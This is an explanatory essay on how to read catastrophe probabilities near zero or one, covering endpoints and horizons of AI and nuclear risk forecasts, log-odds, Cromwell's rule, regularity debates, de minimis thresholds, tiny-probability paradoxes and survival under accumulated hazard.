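# Catastrophe probabilities near zero or one, and whether a finite assessment can certify safety

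## What a probability of catastrophe states

A probability of catastrophe is a number between zero and one that expresses how likely a very large disaster is, such as human extinction or the death of a tenth of the world's people. Physicists, risk analysts, philosophers and professional forecasters publish such numbers. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 of them on 13 kinds of hazard. Some published values are so close to zero or one that readers take them to mean "impossible" or "inevitable".

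Three claims show how widely estimates of catastrophe vary. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) derived an upper limit of two in a billion a year on the risk that a new particle accelerator would destroy the Earth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts on a standing survey panel gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) by 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, according to the summary of their book in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

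Readers can't usefully compare these claims until each has an endpoint (the exact outcome), a horizon (the period in which it may occur), a conditioning event (what the forecaster assumes is true) and a source (the record, model, argument or judgment behind the number).

### Endpoint and horizon

The panel's 2% is the probability that deaths within a five-year period exceed a tenth of the population at the start of that period. Today that would mean over 800 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the same survey, which ran in May and June 2026, the median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. This figure is about thirty times larger because the endpoint is milder; the panel, technology and deadline are the same.

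A study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a different threshold. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, its 272 experts counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. They judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that level by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the probability of its own, much worse catastrophe at 0.3% by the same year. The two groups might not disagree, because they used the word "catastrophe" for different outcomes.

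In surveys of AI researchers, what a probability means also depends on the question's wording. In 2023 the median answer to one much-quoted question was 5%, which reports often call the chance of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the question, which covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents should therefore also count outcomes in which humanity survives forever under the rule of machines.

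Natural hazards have the same difficulty. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cites a risk of one in a hundred million a year that an asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, give one in ten million a year for an "extinction-level" impact. Both figures are probabilities of a collision. Kent considers it "very plausible" that humans would be among the species wiped out, but calculating the probability of extinction requires a numerical estimate of how likely that is.

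Time horizons are just as easy to misreport. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which ends about four years after he wrote. If the hazard rate (the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has yet occurred) stays constant, 10% over ten years is equivalent to between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030. The summary's 10% by the end of 2030 is equivalent to about 22% over ten years, so the change in wording roughly doubled the risk.

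Other figures have no time horizon. The question put to researchers in 2023 set no deadline, so 5% might mean 5% by 2050 or 5% ever. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI language models and obtained a median of 10%, with nine in ten estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates are close to one another, but the period they cover is also unspecified. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls that the remedy of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford adds that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everyone. A deadline is still useful, because without one two people cannot tell whether they disagree.

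A correct annual probability can also mislead when it is applied to a long period. Dar and colleagues concluded from their bound of two in a billion a year that the accelerator could safely run for 500 million years. Kent points out that this is wrong. At that rate, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years is one, and the probability of at least one is about 63%.

### Conditions and sources

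Yudkowsky and Soares's claim has an "if" in it, and people who quote it as a forecast of doom tend to drop the "if". Write C for the catastrophe and B for the event that somebody builds the machine. The overall probability is

P(C) = P(C given B) × P(B) + P(C given not B) × P(not B).

Someone who gives B a 20% probability before 2050, and C a 95% probability if B happens, gets 19% from the first term, assuming the catastrophe would follow B immediately. That person can sincerely say both "it would almost certainly kill us" and "it probably won't happen by 2050". Critics often dispute only P(B). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that AI's advances do not establish a capacity for self-sustaining self-improvement and doubts that human-level general AI is near. If he is right, P(B) is lower for any early date, but P(C given B) is unchanged.

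The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel varied widely with the assumed pace of AI progress. Asked to suppose slow progress, with AI still a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert put the probability of the panel's catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Under rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The panel's 2% by 2050 assumes neither scenario. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the researchers' survey, partly because some questions told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence. His objection is strongest when the answers are later quoted without that assumption.

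Even a forecast that sounds unconditional has conditions. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) gives the example of a radioactive nucleus. Strong heating or irradiation may change the chance that it decays in a given time, so even this figure is conditional on the state of the laboratory. For catastrophes, the usual unstated condition is "business as usual". Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep reducing a risk about as much as they did when the forecaster assessed it. They suspect that this overstates future risk, since new technology and policy may help. The forecast can itself change this condition, because people who take a threat seriously may work harder to remove it.

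A figure may be an estimate of the risk or only an upper limit on it. The accelerator figure is a limit, derived from the absence of something astronomers would have seen if the risk were larger. Kent stresses that such a result gives no information about the actual value of the risk, which may be zero and, if current physics is right, is zero. A figure can also have almost no source. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that the first atomic bomb tests went ahead because a calculation put the chance of global catastrophe slightly below three in a million. Kent found no such estimate in the scientific analysis of the danger, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head".

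*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* supports this point with an invented forecast, an 80% chance that aliens land within ten years. Everyone would ask for the evidence, and the percentage would add nothing to it. The example shows that a probability stated without reasons deserves no deference. It gives less support to the essay's larger claim, that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too unreliable for policy, because some forecasters do give reasons, which have to be addressed separately.

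### Frequency, model output and credence

Nuclear war shows how one hazard can yield three kinds of probability. The most familiar is a long-run frequency. As the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov formulated it, if the same conditions recur a great many times, the share of occasions on which an event happens will differ only very slightly from its probability. Researchers have no long run of nuclear wars between great powers to count, but they can count crises. Rowe and Beard describe how Martin Hellman used the historical record to estimate the frequency of crises like the Cuban missile crisis, rather than the frequency of nuclear war itself.

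Hellman needed a model to get from crises to war, so he multiplied the probabilities of four events, each of which leads to the next. A separate model by Barrett and colleagues put the annual probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. If the annual probability stayed constant for fifty years, the probability of such a war in that period would be 0.05% at the bottom of the range and about 97% at the top. A single model's result can therefore range from near zero to near one. Rowe and Beard warn that policy makers and journalists tend to pick one number from such a range, or to ignore the risk because so little seems to be known. They rightly argue that an upper end of 7% a year is a reason to pay more attention.

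A model's output also depends on the inputs people give it. Beard and colleagues cite two assessments of the risk that laboratory research on influenza starts a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Two people who have read Hellman and Barrett might settle on 1% and 0.1% a year for nuclear war without either having miscounted anything. No record of past cases will show directly which of them is right, but credences are not arbitrary, because forecasters owe reasons that others can attack. Beard and colleagues treat that duty as part of the subjective account of probability. Nearly all forecasts of AI catastrophe are credences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the answers in the latest round of the AI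 researchers' survey, in which the median rose to 10%, as expert judgments about an unprecedented risk rather than calculations from measured frequencies.

### Odds, log-odds and expected loss

Percentages are a poor scale for probabilities near zero or one. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by ten.

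| Probability | Odds for the event | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1 to 999,999,999 | −9 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | +3 |

On a percentage scale, 0.1% is less than a tenth of a point from one in a billion and almost fifty points from 50%. In base-10 log-odds, 0.1% is closer to 50%, which is three units away, than to one in a billion, which is six units away. Log-odds also measure how much evidence it takes to change a forecast. An observation that is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by ten, which adds one unit whatever the starting probability. Reaching even odds therefore takes three independent observations of that strength from 0.1% and nine from one in a billion.

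A percentage scale can make very different small probabilities look the same. On a chart 10 cm tall that runs from 0 to 100%, 1% sits a millimetre above the bottom and 0.0001% sits a ten-thousandth of a millimetre above it, so a reader sees both as zero. But the expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome times its size, is ten thousand times larger at 1%. For the death of eight billion people, it is 80 million lives at 1% and 8,000 at 0.0001%.

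Kent did this calculation for the accelerator. The bound on the risk over its planned ten years of operation was two in a hundred million, so with six billion people alive at the time, the expected number of deaths could be as high as 120. He argued that no government would have authorised the machine if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, so the bound alone could not justify calling the risk negligible. Alvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the bound, thought it "absurd" to multiply it by the world's population. The accelerator would have killed either nobody or everybody, so 120 deaths was never a possible result. But Kent needs only the weaker premise that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number, and he defends it by appealing to the ordinary risk aversion that leads people to buy insurance.

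The expected loss depends heavily on which lives count. Kent roughly estimates that 10<sup>17</sup> human lives are still to come, assuming the Earth lasts another billion years. At the same probability, counting them raises the expected loss from 120 lives to two billion.

### Forecasts near one

A forecast of 99.9% for catastrophe is also a forecast of 0.1% for its absence under the same conditions and by the same date. The log-odds of the two differ only in sign. Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe is therefore claiming that its absence is extremely improbable, and needs the same kind of support as a physicist who calls an accelerator safe. Either claim can be undermined by a hidden error in the argument, a record too short to reveal rare events, or a habit of overconfidence. An ordinary logarithmic axis obscures this symmetry because it spreads out values near zero and squeezes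 together those near one, whereas a log-odds axis spreads out both.

Raising the probability of catastrophe from 0.0001% to 1% multiplies the expected deaths by ten thousand, while raising it from 99% to 99.9999% increases them by only about 1%. But the second change also cuts the chance of survival by a factor of ten thousand, which matters most when deciding whether a rescue is worth attempting.

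Near-certainty by some date also differs from a probability that tends to one. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* puts the rate at which cosmic events sterilise a habitable planet at no more than about one per billion years. If a planet faced exactly that rate forever, its probability of catastrophe would be one in ten million over the next century and 99.9% over the next 6.9 billion years. The probability tends to one as the horizon grows, but it does not reach one at any finite date. *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe (2026)* builds this into its definitions. When the chance of catastrophe at each step is above zero and below one, the chance of surviving any finite number of steps is above zero.

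An estimate of 0.999 applies to one stated period and leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance that the catastrophe does not happen in that period. The statement that the probability tends to one gives no value for any particular period. It follows from an assumption about the hazard rate at all future times, and it can be true even if the risk over the next century is far below 1%.

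## Impossible, probability zero and negligible

A forecaster who writes "0%" beside a catastrophe may mean that the event would be a contradiction, that the laws of nature forbid it, that its probability is exactly zero, or that its probability is too small to matter. These claims need very different kinds of support.

An event is logically impossible if its description contradicts itself. A war that everyone survives and that kills a million people is impossible in this sense, and nobody needs evidence to rule it out. An event is physically impossible if the laws of nature exclude it, as they exclude a machine that does work forever without a source of energy. People know those laws only through evidence, so a claim of physical impossibility has a condition in it. If L is the claim that the laws are as physicists believe, and D is a disaster that those laws exclude, then P(D given L) is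 zero, but

P(D) = P(D given not L) × P(not L),

which is above zero unless one of the two factors is zero. Kent's remark that the accelerator risk is zero if current physics is right is a claim about P(D given L).

Probability zero is a value that a person or a model assigns to an event. A negligible probability is above zero, and calling it negligible is a decision to act as if it were zero. Whether that decision is sensible depends on what would be lost, so a one-in-a-million chance may be negligible for a missed train but not for the loss of a city.

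### How an event of probability zero can happen

Suppose a dart lands at random on a line one metre long, and stretches of equal length are equally likely to contain the landing point. The probability that it lands in any given centimetre is then 1/100. For every positive whole number n, the exact midpoint lies inside a stretch 1/n of a metre long, so the probability of hitting it is at most 1/n. The only non-negative real number that is at most 1/n for every n is zero, so the midpoint has probability zero. The same argument applies to every other point on the line, and the dart has to land on one of them, so an event of probability zero happens on every throw.

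Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, gives this argument for the vertical line that bisects a dartboard. He adds a more realistic case, a physical constant whose value experiments have narrowed to a range. Any value in the range may be the true one, but a scientist who spreads her credence evenly over the range must give each value probability zero.

These zeros do not have to add up to zero. The standard rule for adding probabilities covers only separate events that can be put in a list, even an endless one, and nobody can list all the points of a line.

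Hitting the midpoint is still mathematically different from an impossible event. As Velleman (2009) explains, modelling a random process starts with identifying the set of all its possible outcomes, called the sample space. Events are subsets of the sample space. "The dart hits the midpoint" is a set containing one outcome, while "the dart hits the midpoint and misses it" is the empty set. Both have probability zero, so their probabilities alone don't show the difference.

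A catastrophe forecast such as "More than a tenth of humanity dies in some five-year period before 2050" covers an enormous range of outcomes, like a stretch of the line rather than a single point. If a model gives it a probability of exactly zero, the modeller has excluded the whole range by assumption and needs to defend that assumption. The dart example doesn't justify it, because it concerns a single point.

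### Priors that never move

A prior is a credence held before some piece of evidence arrives. By Bayes' theorem, the credence in a hypothesis H after learning evidence E is

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(E) = P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not H) × P(not H).

If P(H) is zero, the numerator in Bayes' theorem is zero, so the posterior probability of H is zero for any evidence with a probability above zero. If P(H) is one, then P(not H) is zero, P(E) equals P(E given H), and the posterior probability is one. Someone who starts at either value stays there no matter how much evidence comes in.

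The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against priors of zero or one for anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". His example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, to which he would give a probability of perhaps one in a million. Suppose astronauts return with samples of cheese, which is a billion times as likely if the moon is cheese as if it is not. The odds move from about a million to one against to about a thousand to one in favour, a probability of about 99.9%. Someone who started at zero would stay there, because zero times a billion is zero.

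Yudkowsky argues that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. On the log-odds scale, 0 lies at minus infinity and 1 at plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can move a probability between them to either end. Just as infinity is not an integer, even though one can count upward forever, he says certainty is not a degree of belief that anyone can reach. Even a die roll is not certain to produce one of the six faces, because the die might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor as it falls.

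This is Cromwell's rule again if taken as advice about the physical world, but it fails as a claim about probability because the axioms require both zero and one. They give the whole sample space a probability of one, so "the die shows six or it does not" gets one and its denial gets zero. The probabilities of "one to six" and "anything else, however strange" must also add up to one. Log-odds only move these values to infinity, so they do not remove them. Yudkowsky accepts that mathematicians would have to rederive many theorems without zero and one, but giving a strange hypothesis a small positive prior does not require this.

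### Should every possible claim get more than zero?

Cromwell's rule is advice about priors, while regularity is the stronger thesis that a rational person gives probability zero only to what she regards as impossible. Under regularity, she must give a probability above zero even to the dart landing exactly on the midpoint.

Two of the four arguments for regularity that Easwaran examines concern learning. David Lewis wanted it to make sense to learn any claim that could be true. The usual formula for conditional probability, P(A and B)/P(B), has no value when P(B) is zero, so Lewis required P(B) to be positive. He and Brian Skyrms also objected that a person who gives a claim probability zero will stubbornly reject it whatever the evidence. Easwaran replies that the formula need not define conditional probability. Karl Popper treated conditional probability as basic, so P(A given B) can have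 a value even when P(B) is zero. If a thrower somehow learns that the dart hit the midpoint exactly, her credence in that can then jump from zero to one. A defender of regularity may answer that nobody could observe a position with infinite precision. Easwaran responds that if nobody could learn the claim, it isn't stubborn to refuse to believe it on other evidence.

A third argument is about betting. A person with credence zero in A should regard it as fair to give away a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true. If A is possible, she may lose a dollar and cannot gain one, which seems unfair. Easwaran accepts that the deal is bad but denies that credence zero commits her to it. Giving the ticket away has an expected value of exactly zero, the same as refusing, so she can refuse on the ground that she could only lose by the deal.

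The remaining argument, probably the one that persuades most people, is that a possible event seems more likely than a contradiction and so should get a higher probability. Easwaran replies that the probabilities need not capture the whole comparison, since the sets already show that one event contains an outcome and the other contains none. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, offers a counterexample to this kind of ranking. He agrees that it places possible events above impossible ones but argues that it gets other comparisons wrong. Easwaran's reply may therefore need repair, although Thong's counterexample does not by itself restore regularity.

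Strict coherence is the demand that credences obey the probability axioms and also satisfy regularity. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek argues that this demand is untenable because regularity conflicts with the standard Bayesian account of rational action. He thinks that giving up regularity causes trouble too. In *Staying Regular?*, he lists what zeros and missing probabilities disrupt: the formula for conditional probability, updating by that formula, the usual test for independence, and expected utility theory. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, he proves that under every assignment of probabilities, uncountably many real possibilities get zero, an infinitesimal, a vague value or no value.

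The main proposal for saving regularity is to use infinitesimals, which are numbers above zero but smaller than every positive real number. The mathematician Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that a consistent number system, the hyperreals, contains them. Skyrms and Lewis proposed assigning infinitesimal probabilities to events like the dart hitting the midpoint.

Timothy Williamson's *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* (2007) is the best-known challenge to this proposal. Someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, starting at second 1. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. A second fair coin, tossed the same way from second 2, should also have probability x of always landing heads, because the starting time should not matter. The first coin's tosses from second 2 onward happen at the same moments as the second coin's, so they too should have probability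 x of all landing heads. But for the first coin to land heads every time, its first toss must land heads, with probability 1/2, and then all the rest must. So x = x/2, and x is zero. The algebra also holds for hyperreals, so x cannot be a positive infinitesimal.

Defenders of infinitesimals deny that starting a second later leaves the probability unchanged. Howson, in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, argues that a corrected version of the proof refutes this assumption, not regularity. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, build a full theory with infinitesimal values and reply to both Williamson and Easwaran. Mancosu and Massas credit such theories with reviving the debate. The drawback is that two physically similar sequences of tosses must get different probabilities if one starts later.

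Easwaran has a different objection, that there are distinctions between hyperreals that no one's beliefs contain. He also shows a problem with calculating the probability of an endless run of heads. If the tosses continued past every ordinary whole number, up to an infinitely large hyperreal number N, the chance that all of them land heads would seem to be 1/2<sup>N</sup>, an infinitesimal. The ordinary endless run must be at least that likely. But for any infinitesimal, some N makes 1/2<sup>N</sup> larger. The probability of the ordinary run would therefore have to be greater than every infinitesimal and less than every positive real number, and no such value exists.

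Easwaran defends assigning probability zero to exact values and endless sequences. An infinitesimal probability is greater than zero but smaller than one divided by any positive whole number. A catastrophe before 2050 is a different sort of event, so a forecaster can take either side in the dispute over zeros and infinitesimals and still follow Cromwell's rule when forecasting it.

### Practical certainty

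Outside philosophy, "impossible" usually means that the probability is positive but very small. The nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot developed a theory of this usage, in which an event is physically impossible if its probability is infinitely small. His example was a heavy cone balancing on its tip. No law of nature forbids this, but the cone would have to stand in one exact position out of a continuum.

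Cournot's principle, as later writers developed it, is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen on a single trial. Kolmogorov included a version in his 1933 axiomatic treatment of probability, alongside the rule about long-run frequencies. The principle links the mathematics to the world. A theorem can show that a thousand tosses of a fair coin will very probably give close to 500 heads, but we need a further principle, such as this one, to expect that they will.

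The words "singled out in advance" are essential. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>, yet anyone who tosses a coin 100 times produces such a sequence. If someone names a sequence beforehand, it is practically certain not to come up.

The French mathematician Émile Borel treated a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> as negligible on the human scale, 10<sup>−15</sup> on the terrestrial scale and 10<sup>−50</sup> on the cosmic scale. He supported the human threshold by observing that Parisians of his time did not stay indoors to avoid a daily risk of roughly one in a million of dying in a traffic accident.

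That observation shows that people neglect such a risk over a single day. Over 80 years the same daily risk adds up to nearly 3%, which is a reason to build safer roads. Borel does set a stricter threshold for greater exposure, since his terrestrial limit is a billion times lower than his human one. A catastrophe that would kill everyone calls for the terrestrial threshold or a stricter one. The accelerator bound of two in a billion a year is well below Borel's human threshold, but it is two million times his terrestrial one.

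### Risks small enough to ignore

The de minimis principle turns practical certainty into a decision rule that lets people ignore a risk if it is small enough. American regulators, including the Environmental Protection Agency, commonly set the cut-off at a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. People exclude a de minimis risk before analysis begins, whereas engineers use numerical risk targets to decide which risks to accept after analysis.

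Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no such threshold belongs in a theory of how people should choose. They start from Martin Peterson's criticism of three ways to set it. The first is to ignore any artificial risk no larger than the natural level, but radon is natural and dangerous, and some risks have no natural level. The second is to ignore harm that nobody could later detect. Peterson responds with Sven Ove Hansson's example of three substances that each raise the probability of death by half a percentage point. Where the background risk is almost zero, doctors can identify the victims. Where it is 1%, they can only estimate how many there were, and where it is 10%, they can't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation, even though the added risk is the same. The third is to ignore any risk below a fixed probability, and Peterson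 asks why anyone should ignore a risk of 1.0 × 10<sup>−6</sup> but not one of 1.00001 × 10<sup>−6</sup>.

Peterson accepts a vague limit, and he thinks nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of 10<sup>−12</sup> falls below it. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that the limit must also depend on how many people bear the risk. In a population of 10<sup>20</sup>, a lifetime risk of 10<sup>−12</sup> per person would mean 100 million expected deaths.

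This dependence leads to their main objection, which a million risks of one in a million each can illustrate. Suppose a factory exposes a million people to a chemical, and each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it. The expected number of deaths is one. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one death is

1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

With ten million people exposed, the probability of at least one death is above 99.99%. A regulator who applies the rule to each person separately finds a negligible risk every time, approves the chemical, and so ignores an almost certain death. Similarly, a person who faces a million different hazards and ignores each of them has a 63% chance of dying from at least one.

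Lundgren and Stefánsson object to the obvious repair, which is to apply the threshold to the total. The total would have to cover everyone the chemical will ever affect and the other chemicals that regulators will approve later, which nobody with ordinary knowledge and time can work out. De minimis rules are usually defended on the grounds that they spare people the effort of analysis, but this one would require a survey of all present and future risks.

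This objection succeeds against the threshold as a principle of rational choice, but it has less force against the modest working habit of examining larger risks first. A safety office cannot investigate everything, so its staff may reasonably work this way, provided they keep adding up the risks they set aside. Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the rule as a useful way to handle risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, return to the choice between local and global application, which anyone defending the rule has to specify.

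Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, abandons the probability threshold and instead lets people ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes. An outcome can be very improbable without being abnormal, such as a particular ticket winning a lottery. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, give three arguments against this version, and Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, answers them and suggests modifications. Even if Smith's answers succeed, the proposal looks risky for catastrophes. It could let people ignore human extinction, which would be about as abnormal as an event can be, even if its probability were well above one in a million.

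### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Expected loss gives people a reason not to ignore small probabilities, but it may give tiny ones too much weight. On Kent's rough figure of 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, a one-in-100-billion chance of losing them all has an expected loss of a million lives, so someone who goes by expected loss must consider it as bad as a million certain deaths. A larger imagined future makes a still smaller probability equally important, without limit.

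Bradley Monton argues that people should treat outcomes below some probability threshold as if they had probability zero, however good or bad those outcomes are. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a letter of 1714. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that accepting such a view and rejecting it both have serious drawbacks.

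In one example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so the expected number of years grows almost tenfold and the trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with a probability below one in 10<sup>21</sup>, and dies that night.

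Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of value is at least one of timid, reckless and non-transitive. A theory is timid if at some point it allows a person to refuse a trade that lowers the probability only slightly, however much larger the prize. It is reckless if it approves of giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. It is non-transitive if each ticket in a series can be better than the one before while the last is not better than the first. If a theory always favours trading a slightly lower probability for a large enough prize, a series of such trades leads from certainty down to any positive probability. Transitivity then makes the last ticket better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

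The same choice arises for harms. A negatively reckless person would rather suffer for many years with certainty than face a tiny chance of vastly more suffering. A negatively timid person refuses a slightly higher probability of suffering even when the amount of suffering would be far smaller.

Monton's view is timid, and its simplest form has a defect that matters for forecasting. It discounts each outcome separately, so the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose the chance of nuclear war this century is 10%, spread evenly over time. A century has about 53 million minutes, so the probability that the war begins in any given minute is about two in a billion. If we discount each minute separately, the whole risk vanishes. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and discounting only the extreme tails, where the probability of an outcome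 at least that bad, or at least that good, is below the threshold. Outcomes in those tails can still break ties.

The repaired view remains timid, and Beckstead and Thomas find timidity hard to accept. They describe a scheme that saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.1. A second scheme saves 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases where the first would have worked and 999 in the other 1%, which is clearly better. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by one. After a thousand changes in total, the scheme saves 10<sup>1003</sup> lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise none. Each change is an improvement, yet a timid theory can imply that the final scheme is no better than the first.

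Others arrive at timidity by claiming that value has an upper limit. How much a good deed matters would then depend on how close the universe already is to that limit. If enough good things had happened long ago in distant galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would be worth almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of the corresponding claim that badness has a limit, because further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad.

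Recklessness has problems of its own. Expected value theory is reckless whenever value has no upper limit, because for any positive probability p some prize is worth more than 1/p times the sure thing. Ordinary risk aversion does not prevent this, because a large enough prize makes up for any reduction in the weight a person gives to a small probability, as long as that weight stays positive. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite good, however small, above every finite certainty, and that these theories conflict with plausible principles on which a prospect that does better in every case must be better. If people handle their uncertainty between moral theories by expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory makes them reckless too.

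Monton accepts that someone may disregard an unlimited loss because its probability falls just below an arbitrary threshold. His opponents accept that a remote enough possibility of a vast enough loss can outweigh any certain good. Beckstead and Thomas endorse neither position and are not inclined to give up transitivity. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to their paradox by treating decision theory as a tool that people may set aside when it leads to absurd results. This avoids all three problems but leaves people without a method for the cases with the greatest stakes. The accelerator bound may well be one of those cases, but the Forecasting Research Institute's 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is not, because it lies far above every threshold that Borel or the regulators proposed.

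## Risk over an unlimited future

A yearly risk too small to matter in any one year can still make catastrophe certain if it continues forever. Several well-known arguments that nuclear war or human extinction is inevitable rely on this reasoning. Whether they succeed depends much more on how the risk changes over time than on how large it is today.

### Survival and accumulated hazard

Divide the future into very short periods of length dt. If the hazard rate at time t is h(t), the chance of getting through one such period, given survival so far, is 1 − h(t)dt. The chance of getting through all of them is the product of these factors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the logarithm of 1 − h(t)dt is very close to −h(t)dt. So the logarithm of the survival probability is minus the sum of all the h(t)dt. This sum is the accumulated hazard, H(t), and the probability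 of surviving to time t is

S(t) = e<sup>−H(t)</sup>.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. This accumulates to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11%. Accumulated hazard can exceed one because it is not a probability. For example, a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to an accumulated hazard of about 1.39.

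If the hazard stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is about 90% over 100 years, 37% over 1,000 and 0.005% over 10,000. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *99.9% Safe Maneuvers* makes the same calculation for a pilot whose stunt kills one time in a thousand. Over a hundred attempts, his chance of dying is roughly 10%.

For any constant hazard above zero, H(t) grows without limit and S(t) tends to zero, so the probability of catastrophe by time t tends to one. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, catastrophe becomes more likely than not after 693 years. At one in a billion a year, this takes 693 million years. The limit is the same in both cases because the hazard is assumed to persist, whatever its size.

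### When the yearly risk falls

Suppose instead that the annual risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its value each year. The accumulated hazard over the whole future is then 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, and the chance of surviving forever is e<sup>−0.1</sup>, about 90%. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, calls such a sequence "survivable". He measures its total risk in "years at risk", the number of years at the initial risk that would be as dangerous as the entire future, which is 100 in this example.

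In general, the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the accumulated hazard over all future time is finite. A yearly risk that falls towards zero may not fall fast enough. If the risk in year n is proportional to 1/n, the total grows without limit, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than a half, as is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. If the risk is proportional to 1/n<sup>2</sup>, the total is finite, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π<sup>2</sup>/6, or about 1.64. More generally, risks proportional to 1/n<sup>k</sup> have a finite total only when k is greater than one.

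The table shows the chance of survival under four hazards that all start at 0.1% a year.

| Years | Constant | Falls 1% a year | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 94% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Forever | 0 | 90% | 0 | 99.8% |

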